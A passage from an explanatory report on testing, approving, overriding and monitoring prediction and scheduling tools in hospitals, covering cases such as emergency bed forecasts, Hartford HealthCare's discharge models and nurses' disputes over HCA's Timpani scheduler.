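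A tool that performs poorly in a local test may still be usable. *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU* (de Hond, Kant and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that helps doctors decide when to move an intensive care patient to a ward by estimating the chance that the patient will return to intensive care or die within seven days. The model had an AUROC of 0.78 at the Amsterdam hospital where it was developed and 0.72 in Leiden, although the two hospitals' patients were similar in age and weight.

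The team then retrained the model on Leiden's own records and added some inputs, including the patient's specialty. The AUROC rose to 0.79. Records from 2011 to 2015 were enough, because adding later years brought no further gain.

Retraining did not fix the probabilities, which were too extreme and, on average, too low. The team corrected them by recalibration, which adjusts a model's output probabilities without refitting the whole model. The published calibration after this step was perfect. Adjusting and testing a model on the same patients can easily produce a perfect result, so a hospital that recalibrates a tool should check it on patients who arrive later.

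Leiden had 577 readmissions or deaths among 10,052 intensive care stays over nine years. Testing a tool that predicts such rare events requires years of records, while an emergency department can record 577 admissions in a few weeks.

### What a random split hides

Few researchers test crowding models as thoroughly as this. Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, reviewed 32 studies from 2020 onwards:

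| What the researchers did | Studies out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Tested the model on a later period than the training data | 9 |
| Tested it at another site | 4 |
| Tested it on live data | 1 |
| Showed a measured improvement in how the department ran | 0 |

The review is incomplete. Wang and colleagues used language models to screen the papers. In a check, the better model missed 16 of 80 relevant papers, although a second model and human reviewers probably caught some of them. The University College London Hospitals forecast, which its developers tested on data from a later period and put into use, is not among the 32. Still, a few missing studies would hardly change the pattern.

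Many of the researchers split their records into training and test sets at random. *Predicting hospital admission at emergency department triage using machine learning* (Hong, Haimovich and Taylor, 2018), an influential early study, also used this design, drawing its training and test visits from the same 40 months. A random split shows whether a model can predict for other patients in the same period, but a hospital needs to know whether it will predict for next month's patients.

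Suppose a hospital has two years of records. It admitted 60 emergency patients a day for 21 months, then opened a same-day treatment unit and admitted 50 a day for the last three months. The model has no input that reflects the new unit.

| How the analyst splits the records | Average forecast | Average number admitted in the test set | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.75 | 58.75 | None |
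| By date, with the last three months held out | 60 | 50 | 10 beds too many |

The random split puts the same mixture of old and new practice in both sets, so the forecast looks unbiased. But the model will forecast almost nine beds too many every day once the hospital starts using it.

In *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, Duckworth, Burns and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of test on a model that predicts how much support patients will need after leaving a hospital in Southampton, England. One test set contained patients whose records were not used in training, and the other contained every stay in the final three months. In about March 2022, the hospital began sending more patients home with some support and fewer to the most intensive kind of care, probably because of a policy change. The model's errors differed in pattern in the later test set,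 which the team took as a sign of drift.

When data are split by date, some patients appear in both the training and test periods, and the model may do better on them than on new patients. This overlap is less of a concern because the hospital will keep seeing many of the same patients. Analysts can report results for new patients separately.

### The procedure

The times and amounts of data below are estimates for an emergency department with about 200 visits a day. They come from the calculations in this section, and no regulator has set them.

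| Step | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the decision, the outcome and the pass marks | About 100 past cases for clinicians to check | 2 weeks |
| Run the tool on past records, and compare it with current practice | The latest 3 months, or 12 to include every season; 2 earlier years if the hospital fits the model itself | 3 to 6 weeks of an analyst's time |
| Run it in silent mode | Every forecast and outcome for about 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
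| Run a pilot that measures effect | Weekly boarding hours and cancelled operations | 8 months or more |

**The hospital should define the decision and the outcome before testing.** "Predict admissions" is too vague to test. A usable definition might be the number of adults doctors will decide to admit between 4 p.m. and midnight, forecast at 4 p.m. for the bed meeting. Clinicians should read about 100 past cases to check that the recorded outcome matches what happened. The Michigan team found the problem with the sepsis model by questioning Epic's definition of the outcome. A hospital that tested the model against that definition could easily have missed it.

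To test the tool on past days, the analyst gives it only the information that staff had at 4 p.m. on each day. This is hard because a record may show when a nurse took a blood sample rather than when the result appeared. If the tool gets results that staff did not yet have, it will look better than it is.

The hospital needs to compare the tool's error with that of its current method on the same days. If bed managers make their own estimates, the hospital should record those too, since a forecast that beats a rolling average may not beat an experienced bed manager.

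The analyst should check the tool's performance within groups as well as on average. To check calibration, the analyst groups patients by their predicted probability of admission and compares each group's prediction with the share admitted. Ten groups of about 400 patients give each share to within five percentage points and require about 4,000 visits, or three weeks of data. The analyst should also calculate bed error by ward type and use the same data to compare groups of patients for the bias audit.

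When testing a forecast on busy days, it is better to choose days that already looked busy when the tool made its forecast, such as those when the department was fullest at 4 p.m. If the analyst instead picks the days with the most admissions, almost any forecast will look too low, because those totals were high partly by chance. The busiest tenth of three months is only nine days, so there is good reason to replay a whole year.

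### The University College London Hospitals forecast

King and colleagues took most of these steps with the hospital's bed planners, who asked for forecasts at 6 a.m., noon, 4 p.m. and 10 p.m., each covering the next four and eight hours. The system sends the forecasts by email.

The software estimates each patient's probability of admission using one of 12 models, depending on how long the patient has been in the emergency department. A patient who arrived 29 minutes ago gets the model trained on data from the first 15 minutes of past visits. The models are separate because staff record more about a patient as the hours pass.

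The software then combines the probabilities, allows for the time limit and adds later arrivals, as in the earlier example of 20 patients. King and colleagues could check the forecast at several of these stages and so tell which part of the system had gone wrong.

They split the data by date and kept the latest 20% of days for testing. The pre-pandemic test set covered 97 days from December 2019 to March 2020. They compared the 4 p.m. forecast for the next eight hours with the hospital's usual method, a six-week average for each day of the week. They repeated the work on data from the pandemic.

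| | Before the pandemic | During the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the 12 models | 0.82 to 0.90 | 0.68 to 0.90 |
| Average absolute error of the forecast | 4.0 beds (17%) | 4.2 beds (30%) |
| Average absolute error of the six-week average | 6.5 beds (32%) | 4.9 beds (33%) |

The forecast was more accurate than the alternative in both periods, but its advantage fell from 2.5 beds to 0.7. The pandemic result slightly overstates its accuracy, because King and colleagues changed one stage to use only the last six weeks of data after seeing how the pandemic had altered waiting times. The eight-hour forecasts were also slightly too low.

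The pre-pandemic comparison was probably too easy for the new forecast. The six-week average covers a whole day, so the hospital subtracted the patients it had already admitted by 4 p.m. to forecast the evening. This method predicts a quiet evening after a busy morning, which makes little sense. The percentages imply about 22 admissions in an evening. If that number varied only by chance, a plain six-week average of evening admissions would miss by about four beds, the same as the new forecast. Real admissions vary more than that, so the new forecast may well still be better than a plain average, but probably by less than 2.5 beds.

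King and colleagues compared their tool with the hospital's existing method, which is the right place to start. Another hospital should also include the best simple method it can think of in the comparison, because improving a spreadsheet costs much less than maintaining 12 models. Logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, also did almost as well as the one they chose.

### Silent mode

In silent mode, the tool runs on live data but staff do not see its output, and an analyst later compares the forecasts with what happened. This reveals faults that a replay of past data cannot, such as a data feed that arrives an hour late or stops at weekends. It is also the last chance to measure accuracy before staff act on the forecasts, which may change the outcome. If bed managers open ten extra beds because the tool predicted a busy night, doctors may admit borderline patients whom they would otherwise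 have sent home, making the forecast look right.

How long this takes depends on how much the daily errors vary. With a standard deviation of five beds, four weeks of forecasts give the average signed error to within about 1.9 beds, with 95% confidence. Twelve weeks narrow that to about 1.1. If errors persist from day to day, for example during a flu outbreak, the hospital needs longer. Large numbers of patients do not make up for a short period. One of the health systems in the sepsis study collected 54,420 encounters in August and September 2024, which was more than enough to estimate an AUROC but included no winter data.

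Youssef and colleagues suggest using the data from silent mode to fine-tune the model, and note that even a small amount of local data can help. The tuned model is new and untested, so the hospital should run it silently on days not used for tuning before anyone relies on it.

### A tool that passes on AUROC and fails on beds

As in a bias audit, the committee has to set the pass marks before anyone sees the results. The obvious choice, a minimum AUROC, is a poor one to rely on. Van Calster and colleagues point out that common thresholds such as 0.7 or 0.8 have no scientific basis.

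EuroSCORE is a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Over the same period, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the model's average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. A hospital that required only an AUROC of at least 0.75 would have approved the model every year, even though it increasingly overestimated deaths.

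The pass marks for a bed forecast should depend on the decision it informs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital buys a tool that predicts at 4 p.m. how many patients will be admitted that evening, and runs it silently for 84 days. The head of patient flow has said that a steady error of one bed is tolerable, and that the tool must be at least 10% more accurate than a six-week average of evening admissions to justify its cost.

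| Measure | Pass mark | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | At least 0.80 | 0.86 | Pass |
| Average absolute error | At least 10% below the six-week average | 4.6 beds against 4.8, or 4% lower | **Fail** |
| Average signed error | Within one bed | 3.0 beds too few | **Fail** |
| Average signed error on the eight days when the department was fullest at 4 p.m. | No more than three beds too few | 5.5 beds too few | **Fail** |

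The tool ranks patients well, but it forecasts an average of 19 admissions per evening when the hospital actually averages 22. A bed manager who cleared only the predicted number of beds would run short on nearly three evenings out of four. The error is too large to be due to chance. If the daily errors have a standard deviation of 4.8 beds, the 95% confidence interval for the average shortfall is two to four beds. An unbiased tool would have an average error of more than one bed by chance in about one in 18 such tests.

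The committee should refuse approval, but it has good reason to test the tool again. The steady shortfall may arise because the vendor trained the model at a hospital that admits fewer of its emergency patients, and recalibration could correct it. Without the shortfall, the average absolute error would be about 3.8 beds, 20% lower than that of the six-week average. The analyst can recalibrate the tool on the 84 days and then run it silently for another 12 weeks. The delay would do little harm, because the six-week average is already nearly as accurate as the tool is now.

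### Whether an accurate forecast helps anyone

A tool can pass all these tests without changing how long patients wait. A forecast of 22 admissions, for example, is little use if the wards have only 15 beds available and staff have no way to free more. King and colleagues assumed that better information would help bed planners, but they found it hard to separate the benefit from the effects of everything else happening in the hospital.

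Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England, shows how difficult it is to measure a benefit. It opened a command centre late in 2019, with up to 30 staff in one room facing a wall of screens. For *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (2024), Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues spent 72 hours observing the centre, interviewed staff, and compared Bradford's records with those of a hospital in Huddersfield, 15 miles away. Some of the centre's software alerts may come from simple rules, so the study was not a direct test of forecasting.

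Staff thought the centre had been invaluable during the pandemic, but the researchers found no improvement in patient flow or safety that they could attribute to it. The quality of the hospital's data got worse, which the researchers blamed on the pandemic. Some front-line staff felt the centre was watching them.

Without the comparison hospital, the results would have looked much better. Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety*, estimated changes in deaths among emergency admissions against the first half of 2018:

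| Phase at Bradford | Change in mortality at Bradford (percentage points) | Change at the comparison hospitals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Programme to improve patient flow | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| Screens introduced | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| Command centre opened | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Staff engagement resumed after the pandemic peak | −2.5 | −3.1 |

The sizes of these changes are doubtful. Mortality at Bradford averaged 1.5% in early 2018 and 1.1% in the last phase, so it could not have fallen by 2.5 points. The estimate must be relative to a rising trend that the researchers projected from six months of data.

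Mebrahtu and colleagues found no significant effect of the technology alone on any of their safety measures. Readmissions within 72 hours improved at Bradford and got worse at the comparison hospitals, but Bradford's improvement began with the patient-flow programme, almost a year before the first screens.

The pandemic began within months of the Bradford command centre's opening, and Huddersfield copied parts of the centre during the study. The evidence therefore does not show that the centre failed, but it supports little enthusiasm. Johnson and colleagues are rather generous in calling command centres a viable approach that hospitals should consider.

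A hospital can learn more from its own pilot if it introduces the forecast separately from other changes. For example, it can show the forecast to bed managers in randomly chosen weeks and hide it in the others, then compare boarding hours and cancelled operations between the two sets of weeks. Staff may carry habits over from one week to the next, which would make the effect look smaller, but a winter surge or a new ward is less likely to distort this comparison than a simple before-and-after one.

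Such a pilot can take months or years. Suppose patients spend an average of 400 hours a week boarding, with a standard deviation of 80 hours from week to week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one-fifth, the hospital needs about 16 weeks with the forecast and 16 without. To detect a fall of one-tenth, it needs about 63 weeks of each, or nearly two and a half years in total. Few hospitals will wait that long, so most pilots can rule out only a large benefit.

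## Clinician sign-off and the power to override

A tool that has passed its silent test will still sometimes be wrong, and hospitals usually rely on a member of staff to notice. Whether that works depends on what the hospital asks that person to approve and whether they can refuse.

### Approving a tool and approving a case

Tool approval is a decision by a responsible person or committee that staff may use a tool. A committee is deciding on tool approval when it refuses a bed-forecasting tool because its forecasts run three beds short. Case sign-off is a clinician's or manager's acceptance of one recommendation before it takes effect, such as when a doctor examines the first patient on a discharge list and agrees that she can go home.

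The committee's validation and the doctor's review catch different errors. If a forecast runs one bed short on average, nobody can tell from a single afternoon, because the number of admissions among the 20 patients in the earlier example varies by about 1.7 beds anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall, an analyst would need records from about 23 afternoons, which the committee has and the doctor doesn't. But the doctor may know that a patient's only carer, her daughter, is abroad until Friday, which won't be in any validation report.

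A hospital therefore can't use clinician review of every case as a reason to skip local validation, or the committee's approval of the tool as a reason to refuse overrides.

Some objections apply only to a tool as a whole. Still (2026) reports in *The Gig Is Up* that UNC Health in North Carolina planned to have nurses bid against each other for extra shifts through software called BidShift, but dropped the plan after an outcry on social media. Turning down one shift would not have helped a nurse who disliked the auction itself. This is why unions want a say in whether tools are approved. A co-president of the California Nurses Association, quoted by 404 Media, demanded that workers and unions be "empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed".

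Few hospitals will give a union a veto, but they can put nurses on the committee. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, worries that developers build clinical tools, and hospitals govern them, without nurses. In an interview with Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, he recommends involving both a nurse who understands the software and one whose work it will change. For a scheduling tool, the second might be a nurse who regularly works nights.

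### Four ways to involve a person

| What the person does | What this catches | Main weakness | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every recommendation | Facts about the case that the model lacks | Becomes a formality when there are many | Sending a patient home, cancelling an operation |
| Reviews only disagreements between staff and tool | Errors by either one | Misses cases where both are wrong | Discharge ranking |
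| Sets limits within which the tool acts alone | Extreme recommendations | Bad decisions inside the limits go through | Rosters, routine messages |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | Repeated errors and unfair patterns | Too late for the person affected | Reminder calls, and as a supplement to the other three |

Having a person approve every recommendation works when there are few of them and the person has something to check them against. Rayus Radiology, an American imaging chain, began receiving complaints in 2026 about a scheduling tool that sometimes linked requests to the wrong patients or listed tests that did not match doctors' orders. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) relays this from Wired, which saw internal documents. Rayus says such broad descriptions do not fairly reflect its safeguards. A clerk who compares each booking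 with the doctor's order could catch such mistakes in seconds.

A clinician can check very little in a bed forecast before signing it, because a total such as "seven beds needed by 8 p.m." does not identify a patient to examine. If a senior nurse is certain that a patient with a 0.8 probability of admission will go home, removing him lowers the forecast by only 0.8 beds, less than half of its usual spread. Her signature on the total would mean only that the number looked plausible. The problem is larger in a command centre such as Cleveland Clinic's, where the software forecasts bed availability, patient demand and staffing together.

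The bed manager should sign off on the action rather than the forecast, because clearing nine beds or cancelling a hip replacement is a decision that someone can defend or refuse. The hospital can let the forecast trigger small, reversible steps automatically, such as a message warning the cleaners of a busy evening, but a named person should approve any decision to cancel an operation.

When a tool ranks patients for discharge, a clinician has to decide on each discharge anyway, so approving every one adds little work. Reviewing disagreements works well for the remaining decision, which is the order in which to assess patients.

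Rosters contain too many decisions to approve individually. A ward with 40 nurses, each working three 12-hour shifts a week, has 720 assignments in six weeks, and a manager who spent 15 seconds on each would need three hours. It is better to set firm limits, such as a maximum number of consecutive shifts and a minimum number of experienced nurses on each shift, and have the software send any breach to a person. Nurses also need a way to appeal against assignments within the limits. Checking a sample every few months can show whether the same people keep getting the night shifts, as novices did under the handwritten rosters in the Taiwanese study.

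### Doctors and a model at Hartford HealthCare

Hartford HealthCare runs seven hospitals in Connecticut with more than 2,400 inpatient beds. With researchers from MIT and a consultancy, it built models that estimate each inpatient's chance of discharge within 24 and 48 hours, risk of death, likely destination and need for intensive care. Unlike the Oxfordshire model, these models do not count deaths as discharges. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers were using the predictions by April 2023.

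Staff see a green alert when a patient's predicted probability of discharge passes a threshold, and can click on any prediction to see which inputs raised or lowered it. The first threshold was 50%. At the main hospital, 70% of the patients with an alert left within 48 hours, and the alerts covered 60% of all such discharges. After three months the clinicians asked for more alerts, even if more of them were wrong. The team lowered the thresholds to 25% for discharge within 24 hours and 40% for discharge within 48 hours. After the change, 62% of the patients with an alert left within 48 hours, and the alerts covered 75% of such discharges. Clinicians were the right people to make that choice, but it should be part of approving the tool because it affects every later case.

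Ward teams at Hartford also record an expected discharge date for each patient and can update it every day. Na and colleagues used these dates as the doctors' predictions. For discharge within 48 hours, the dates had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.69 across the seven hospitals, compared with 0.75 to 0.83 for the models.

This comparison probably overstates the models' advantage. An expected discharge date is partly a target, and busy teams may move it when it passes. For the example patient in the paper, the date was 24 March for the first three days and was then postponed a day at a time until the patient left on 28 March. At one hospital, the dates ranked patients barely better than chance. This is more likely due to how staff filled in the field than to an inability to recognise patients who were nearly well.

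Na and colleagues then tried two ways of combining the predictions. One flagged a patient when both the doctor and the alert expected a discharge, and the other when either did. The table gives results for the main hospital. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the others, assuming that the alert did as well here as in the hospital's wider test.

| Who expects discharge within 48 hours | Share of flagged patients who left in time | Share of discharges flagged |
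|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 50% | 68% |
| Green alert | 62% | 75% |
| Both | 72% | about 55% |
| Either | about 49% | 88% |

The combinations beat the doctors' dates at all seven hospitals. Requiring agreement raised the share of correct flags by 12 to 29 percentage points, and accepting either raised the share of discharges found by 10 to 29 points. A ward can't have both gains at once, because they come from opposite rules. The patients that the second rule found went home within 48 hours anyway, so the result shows better forecasting. The paper's abstract overstates this by describing it as enabling more discharges.

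According to the abstract, combining the predictions also enables fewer readmissions. The evidence comes from before the models went into routine use, when patients who would have had a green alert were 3.1 percentage points less likely to return within 30 days of leaving than those who would not. Patients whom the model rates as nearly ready to leave are probably less ill, so this difference does not show that alerts prevent readmissions. It is still a good reason to look again at a patient who has no green alert but whom the doctor wants to discharge.

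Adding human judgement to a model does not always help. In 2025 the Mount Sinai Health System in New York compared triage nurses' predictions of admission with a model's on nearly 50,000 emergency visits. Combining the two did not significantly improve on the model alone. Triage nurses predict within minutes of meeting a patient, while a ward doctor may have known the patient for days, which could explain why the result differed from Hartford's. A hospital should test the combination on its own data before it asks nurses to enter a prediction for every patient.

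### What explains the shorter stays

Na and colleagues report that the tool reduced the average length of stay by 0.67 days. They compared 15 units that used it fully in early 2023 with 12 that had not finished introducing it, over the same three months of each year.

| Average stay in days, 15 January to 15 April | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units with the tool | 4.76 | 5.10 | 4.98 |
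| 12 comparison units | 4.96 | 5.40 | 5.85 |

Stays in the units with the tool were 0.22 days longer in 2023 than in 2021, while stays in the comparison units rose by 0.89 days. The 0.67-day figure is the difference between these increases, not a fall in stays in the units with the tool. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that stays in both groups would have risen equally without the tool.

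The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If the comparison starts in 2022, the benefit is 0.57 days. Between 2021 and 2022, stays had already risen 0.10 days less in the units with the tool than in the other units, which Na and colleagues attribute to a pilot in five of the units with the tool. If that gap would have grown by the same amount each year anyway, the benefit would be 0.47 days. Only one of the three years came before the pilot, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

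The network also did not assign the tool to units at random. It chose the first hospitals for expansion partly because they were willing to experiment, and the pilot relied on lead doctors who met the technical team every week. A unit with an enthusiastic lead doctor might shorten its stays even without new software. Na and colleagues acknowledge that they controlled only for basic differences between units and that a few very long stays could distort the averages. They rightly point out that some doctors in the comparison units also used the predictions, which would hide part of the benefit, but the choice of units seems the bigger problem.

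Their projected gain of $55 million to $72 million a year rests on the 0.67 days, so it is at least as uncertain.

Daniel Kombert, a Hartford executive and one of Na's co-authors, later reported a smaller reduction of around 5% in overall length of stay (Siwicki, 2026, *Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics*). The earlier figure of 0.67 days would be about 12% of the stay that Na and colleagues expected without the tool, though the two figures cover different groups of patients. Kombert credits the 5% to the predictions combined with standardised daily rounds, a discharge date set by the physician, and keeping doctors on one unit where possible. This account is more believable, and it leaves the predictions' own contribution unknown. Hartford also co-founded the company that built the tool, so an independent trial would be very useful.

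### Discussing the cases where doctor and model disagree

Hartford's ward teams now use the model mainly to decide what to discuss. The team reviews each patient together, the physician then sets an expected discharge date, and the team compares that date with the model's prediction. When the two differ, the team looks for the reason.

The doctor should record the date before the alert appears on the screen. If the doctor sees the prediction first, the date may drift towards it, and agreement between the two then means much less.

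The main hospital's figures give a rough idea of the workload. For every 100 patients who leave within 48 hours, the doctor and the alert would both flag about 76 patients and disagree about another 104. A 30-bed ward with ten patients due to leave would have about ten disagreements, which would take 20 minutes to discuss at two minutes each.

When only the alert predicts a discharge, about 45% of the patients leave in time, and the team should ask what is delaying the discharge. When only the doctor predicts one, about 22% do, and it is useful to ask whether the patient is ready to leave, especially given the readmission figures.

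Kombert's account emphasises finding barriers and avoiding needlessly long stays, which is the first of those questions. A meeting limited to that question will put steady pressure on doctors to discharge patients earlier. Kombert also says that less experienced physicians may be more cautious about discharge. They are probably also the least willing to challenge a green alert in front of colleagues.

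Reviewing only disagreements won't catch the cases where the doctor and the model are both wrong. Of the 76 patients whom both flag, about 21 don't leave in time, and both miss about 12 of the 100 discharges. Someone should review a sample of these cases every month.

### The case against relying on vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the computer did not flag it. Conscientious people can develop it too. Suppose a manager reviews 50 recommendations a day and 98% are correct. About one a day is wrong, so she would be right 98% of the time if she approved them all unread. After a few months, a busy manager may do roughly that. A more accurate tool makes this worse, because errors are rarer and she gets less practice at spotting them.

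Hartford's models produce eight predictions for each patient, so a doctor with 20 patients would have 160 numbers to read every morning. Na and colleagues introduced coloured alerts because staff could not keep up with that many. The alerts save time, but a doctor who looks only at the colour won't know whether the probability was 41% or 90%.

Clinicians can also be held responsible for decisions they have little real power to refuse. A doctor can always decline to discharge a patient, but when a dozen people are waiting in the emergency department and the screen shows a green alert, only refusing requires an explanation. If the patient comes back a week later, the doctor's name is on the discharge. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes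 for Nursing*, argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

Dropping clinician sign-off on individual cases and relying on testing is reasonable for reminder calls, but a discharge model can lack information that staff have. Hartford's model did not include notes about palliative care discussions or about whether a care facility had accepted the patient. Its data were also eight hours old when they arrived each morning, so staff who had spoken to the patient at breakfast had more recent information.

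Hospitals can reduce the amount of checking by having doctors form their own view first and then review only the cases where the tool disagrees. This helps with both time pressure and automation bias. To measure the remaining risk, a hospital can show staff past cases in a training session, including some where the tool was badly wrong. If staff catch only half of the bad recommendations, the committee should not approve a tool on the assumption that they will catch nearly all of them.

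Neither remedy gives the person signing the power to refuse. A signature from someone without that power would not meet the European requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems either.

### Nurses' objections to the Timpani scheduler

The dispute over Timpani is largely about who can change a schedule. HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, developed this scheduling tool with the software company Palantir and launched it in 2023. HCA describes it as a rules-based algorithm, although Justice says in *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* that it also forecasts staffing needs. Timpani compares millions of possible schedules using nurses' preferences, their skills and the scheduling rules. HCA says more than 130 of its hospitals use it, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026).

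Wells and Park wrote their report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The report opens with a nurse called Susan, who spends a week failing to find anyone able to override her hospital's scheduler. Susan is a fictional composite, so her story illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of it.

格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news brief, summarises the evidence, which comes from eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60. All of them belonged to the union National Nurses United. Nurses reported that Timpani had given them six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. Wells and Park accept that their sample is too small to show how common these problems are. HCA replies that the opinions of 16 union members can't measure the software's performance,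 and that the software has saved nurse managers a lot of time.

*HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) also describes ignored preferences and staffing concerns at several sites. According to Bot Mutiny, nurses told Wired that some local managers could at first edit the schedules themselves, but that staff must now refer problem shifts to a central team in Nashville, which decides without speaking to them. Two of the nurses said that when the team refuses, attempts to swap the shift succeed about half the time.

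HCA says that nursing leaders, not the tool, make the final decisions. Both accounts could be true if the leaders with the final say don't work on the ward. *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), an article in HCA Healthcare's own magazine, describes a more local arrangement at one Tennessee hospital, where a director promised staff that she would review the schedules herself. Central review can limit favouritism by local managers, but a team in another state can't see that tonight's four nurses are all newly qualified.

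HCA's numbers and the nurses' numbers mostly measure different things. HCA says that Timpani schedules nurses on an average of 1% of the days they ask to have off. A nurse in Missouri said that within a year this had happened to essentially everyone at her workplace. If nurses each request four days off a month, a 1% rate would affect about 38% of them in a year, and a 5% rate would affect more than 90%. An average across the whole chain therefore can't disprove a complaint about one hospital. HCA's average also leaves out requests for particular shifts. A critical care nurse in Florida requested 50 particular shifts in four months, and the software gave her a different one more than half the time.

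HCA also reports that over 98% of schedules include a mix of skills and experience. A schedule covers dozens of shifts, so depending on how HCA counts, it could qualify as mixed even if every nurse but one is a beginner on some nights. The Florida nurse, a union leader, said she had worked such shifts and had delayed care for the sickest patients while she helped her colleagues.

The benefits HCA reports are mainly savings in managers' time. In Schlosser, *HCA Healthcare’s strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence*, an HCA executive writes that scheduling at one site now takes two to three hours per cycle. A fair calculation would subtract the time nurses spend on appeals and swaps.

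These accounts show that the scheduler can produce a bad shift and that some nurses struggle to get it changed, but not how often this happens or whether the old handmade schedules were better. HCA could settle much of this by publishing the number of appeals, how many succeed and how long they take. The union says HCA has rejected its requests for information. A former HCA data science manager who sued the company in July 2026 alleges that it routinely deleted data needed to audit the tool and fired her for raising concerns. As of early October, HCA had not formally responded in court.

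Wells and Park also argue that the problem is understaffing to cut costs, not a shortage of nurses. HCA rejects the claim that Timpani is designed to reduce staffing at patients' expense. If Wells and Park are right, the staffing target is too low, and overriding individual shifts won't fix it. The nurses who planned a protest in Tampa for 2 December 2026 also objected to more than individual shifts. They wanted HCA to end its contracts with Palantir, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026).

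### What a working override needs

Every shift needs a named person who can override the prediction tool without asking headquarters. For rosters, this could be the charge nurse or the site manager, who must be able to call in another nurse that night. For discharges it is the treating doctor, and for beds it is the bed manager on duty. A central team can review the decision the next day.

The person who signs off needs time to do it, and the hospital has to include that time in the staffing plan. If a scheduling tool saves a manager six hours per cycle, it seems fair to spend two of them on checking the schedule and answering appeals. Overriding should also take no more effort than accepting, because people will accept if that takes one click and refusing takes a form and a phone call.

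The record should contain the tool's original recommendation, the clinician's decision, the reason for it and what happened afterwards. A short list of reasons is enough, such as "patient not ready", "no care at home", "data out of date" and "wrong skills on shift", with room for a sentence of explanation.

Staff won't give honest reasons for overrides if they expect to suffer for them. In a September 2026 survey, 65% of nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking (Diaz, 2026, *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*). People who already feel watched may see an override log as another way to score them. The hospital should promise in writing not to use override rates to appraise or rank individuals. It can make an exception for clear abuse, such as a manager who keeps giving friends the weekend off.

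Someone then has to read the log. The tool's accountable owner and its clinical owner can do this together once a month.

| Pattern in the log | Possible explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides for months | The tool is very good, or staff have stopped checking | Test staff on past cases with known errors |
| One ward overrides far more than the others | The model lacks something about that ward | Ask the ward, then check the inputs |
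| Overrides cluster at one time of day | The data arrive late | Compare the time stamps |
| Only senior doctors refuse discharge alerts | Junior doctors don't feel able to | Ask them privately |
| Changes to the roster favour the same few nurses | Favouritism | Compare nights and weekends for each nurse |

When a doctor overrides a prediction tool and keeps a patient in hospital, it is hard to judge whether the override was right, because nobody can know how the patient would have managed at home. A senior clinician can read a sample of the notes but can offer only an opinion.

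Bed forecasts are easier to check. Bed managers should record how many admissions they expect separately from how many beds they decide to clear, since they may sensibly clear nine beds when they expect seven patients. After a few months, the hospital can compare their estimates and the tool's with actual admissions. If the managers are more accurate on the evenings when they disagree with the tool, they have information the tool lacks, and the hospital should look for it first in the reasons they recorded.

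## Monitoring a tool in use

An override log records only the errors that staff notice. A hospital also has to look for faults that ward staff cannot see, such as a laboratory feed that has stopped or a forecast that has been three beds too low for a month. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's monitoring framework, which covers system integrity (whether the software and its data connections work), performance, and impact. Each tool has a written plan that sets out which measures to watch, when to review them, and who does what when they change.

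The table adapts this to a bed forecast. It splits performance into two layers, because a hospital can check a model's inputs immediately but has to wait for outcomes. The intervals are a matter of judgement.

| Layer | What to watch | How often | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Age of the newest record, number of records, missing values | Every time the forecast runs | Technical owner, or IT on call |
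| Inputs | Shares of patients by age, arrival mode and tests ordered | Weekly | Analyst |
| Prediction quality | Signed and absolute bed error, calibration | Daily chart, monthly review | Accountable owner, with the analyst |
| Use and effect | Overrides, boarding hours, cancelled operations, differences between groups | Monthly | Accountable and clinical owners |

*State of the AI* describes a radiology team whose monitoring software e-mails IT staff about technical failures. The team also reviews usage, failures and data drift every week to find trends that daily checks miss.

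### Broken feeds and missing values

A failed feed may not produce an error message. Many models fill a gap with a typical value, or treat the absence of a test as a sign that nobody was worried about the patient.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports an example from the University Hospital of Bern, where a model warns intensive care staff of failing circulation. Among patients whose circulation did fail within the next eight hours, the model's average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily take the falling score as a sign of recovery. Testing during development had shown only a minor effect because it left out the periods when key measurements were missing.

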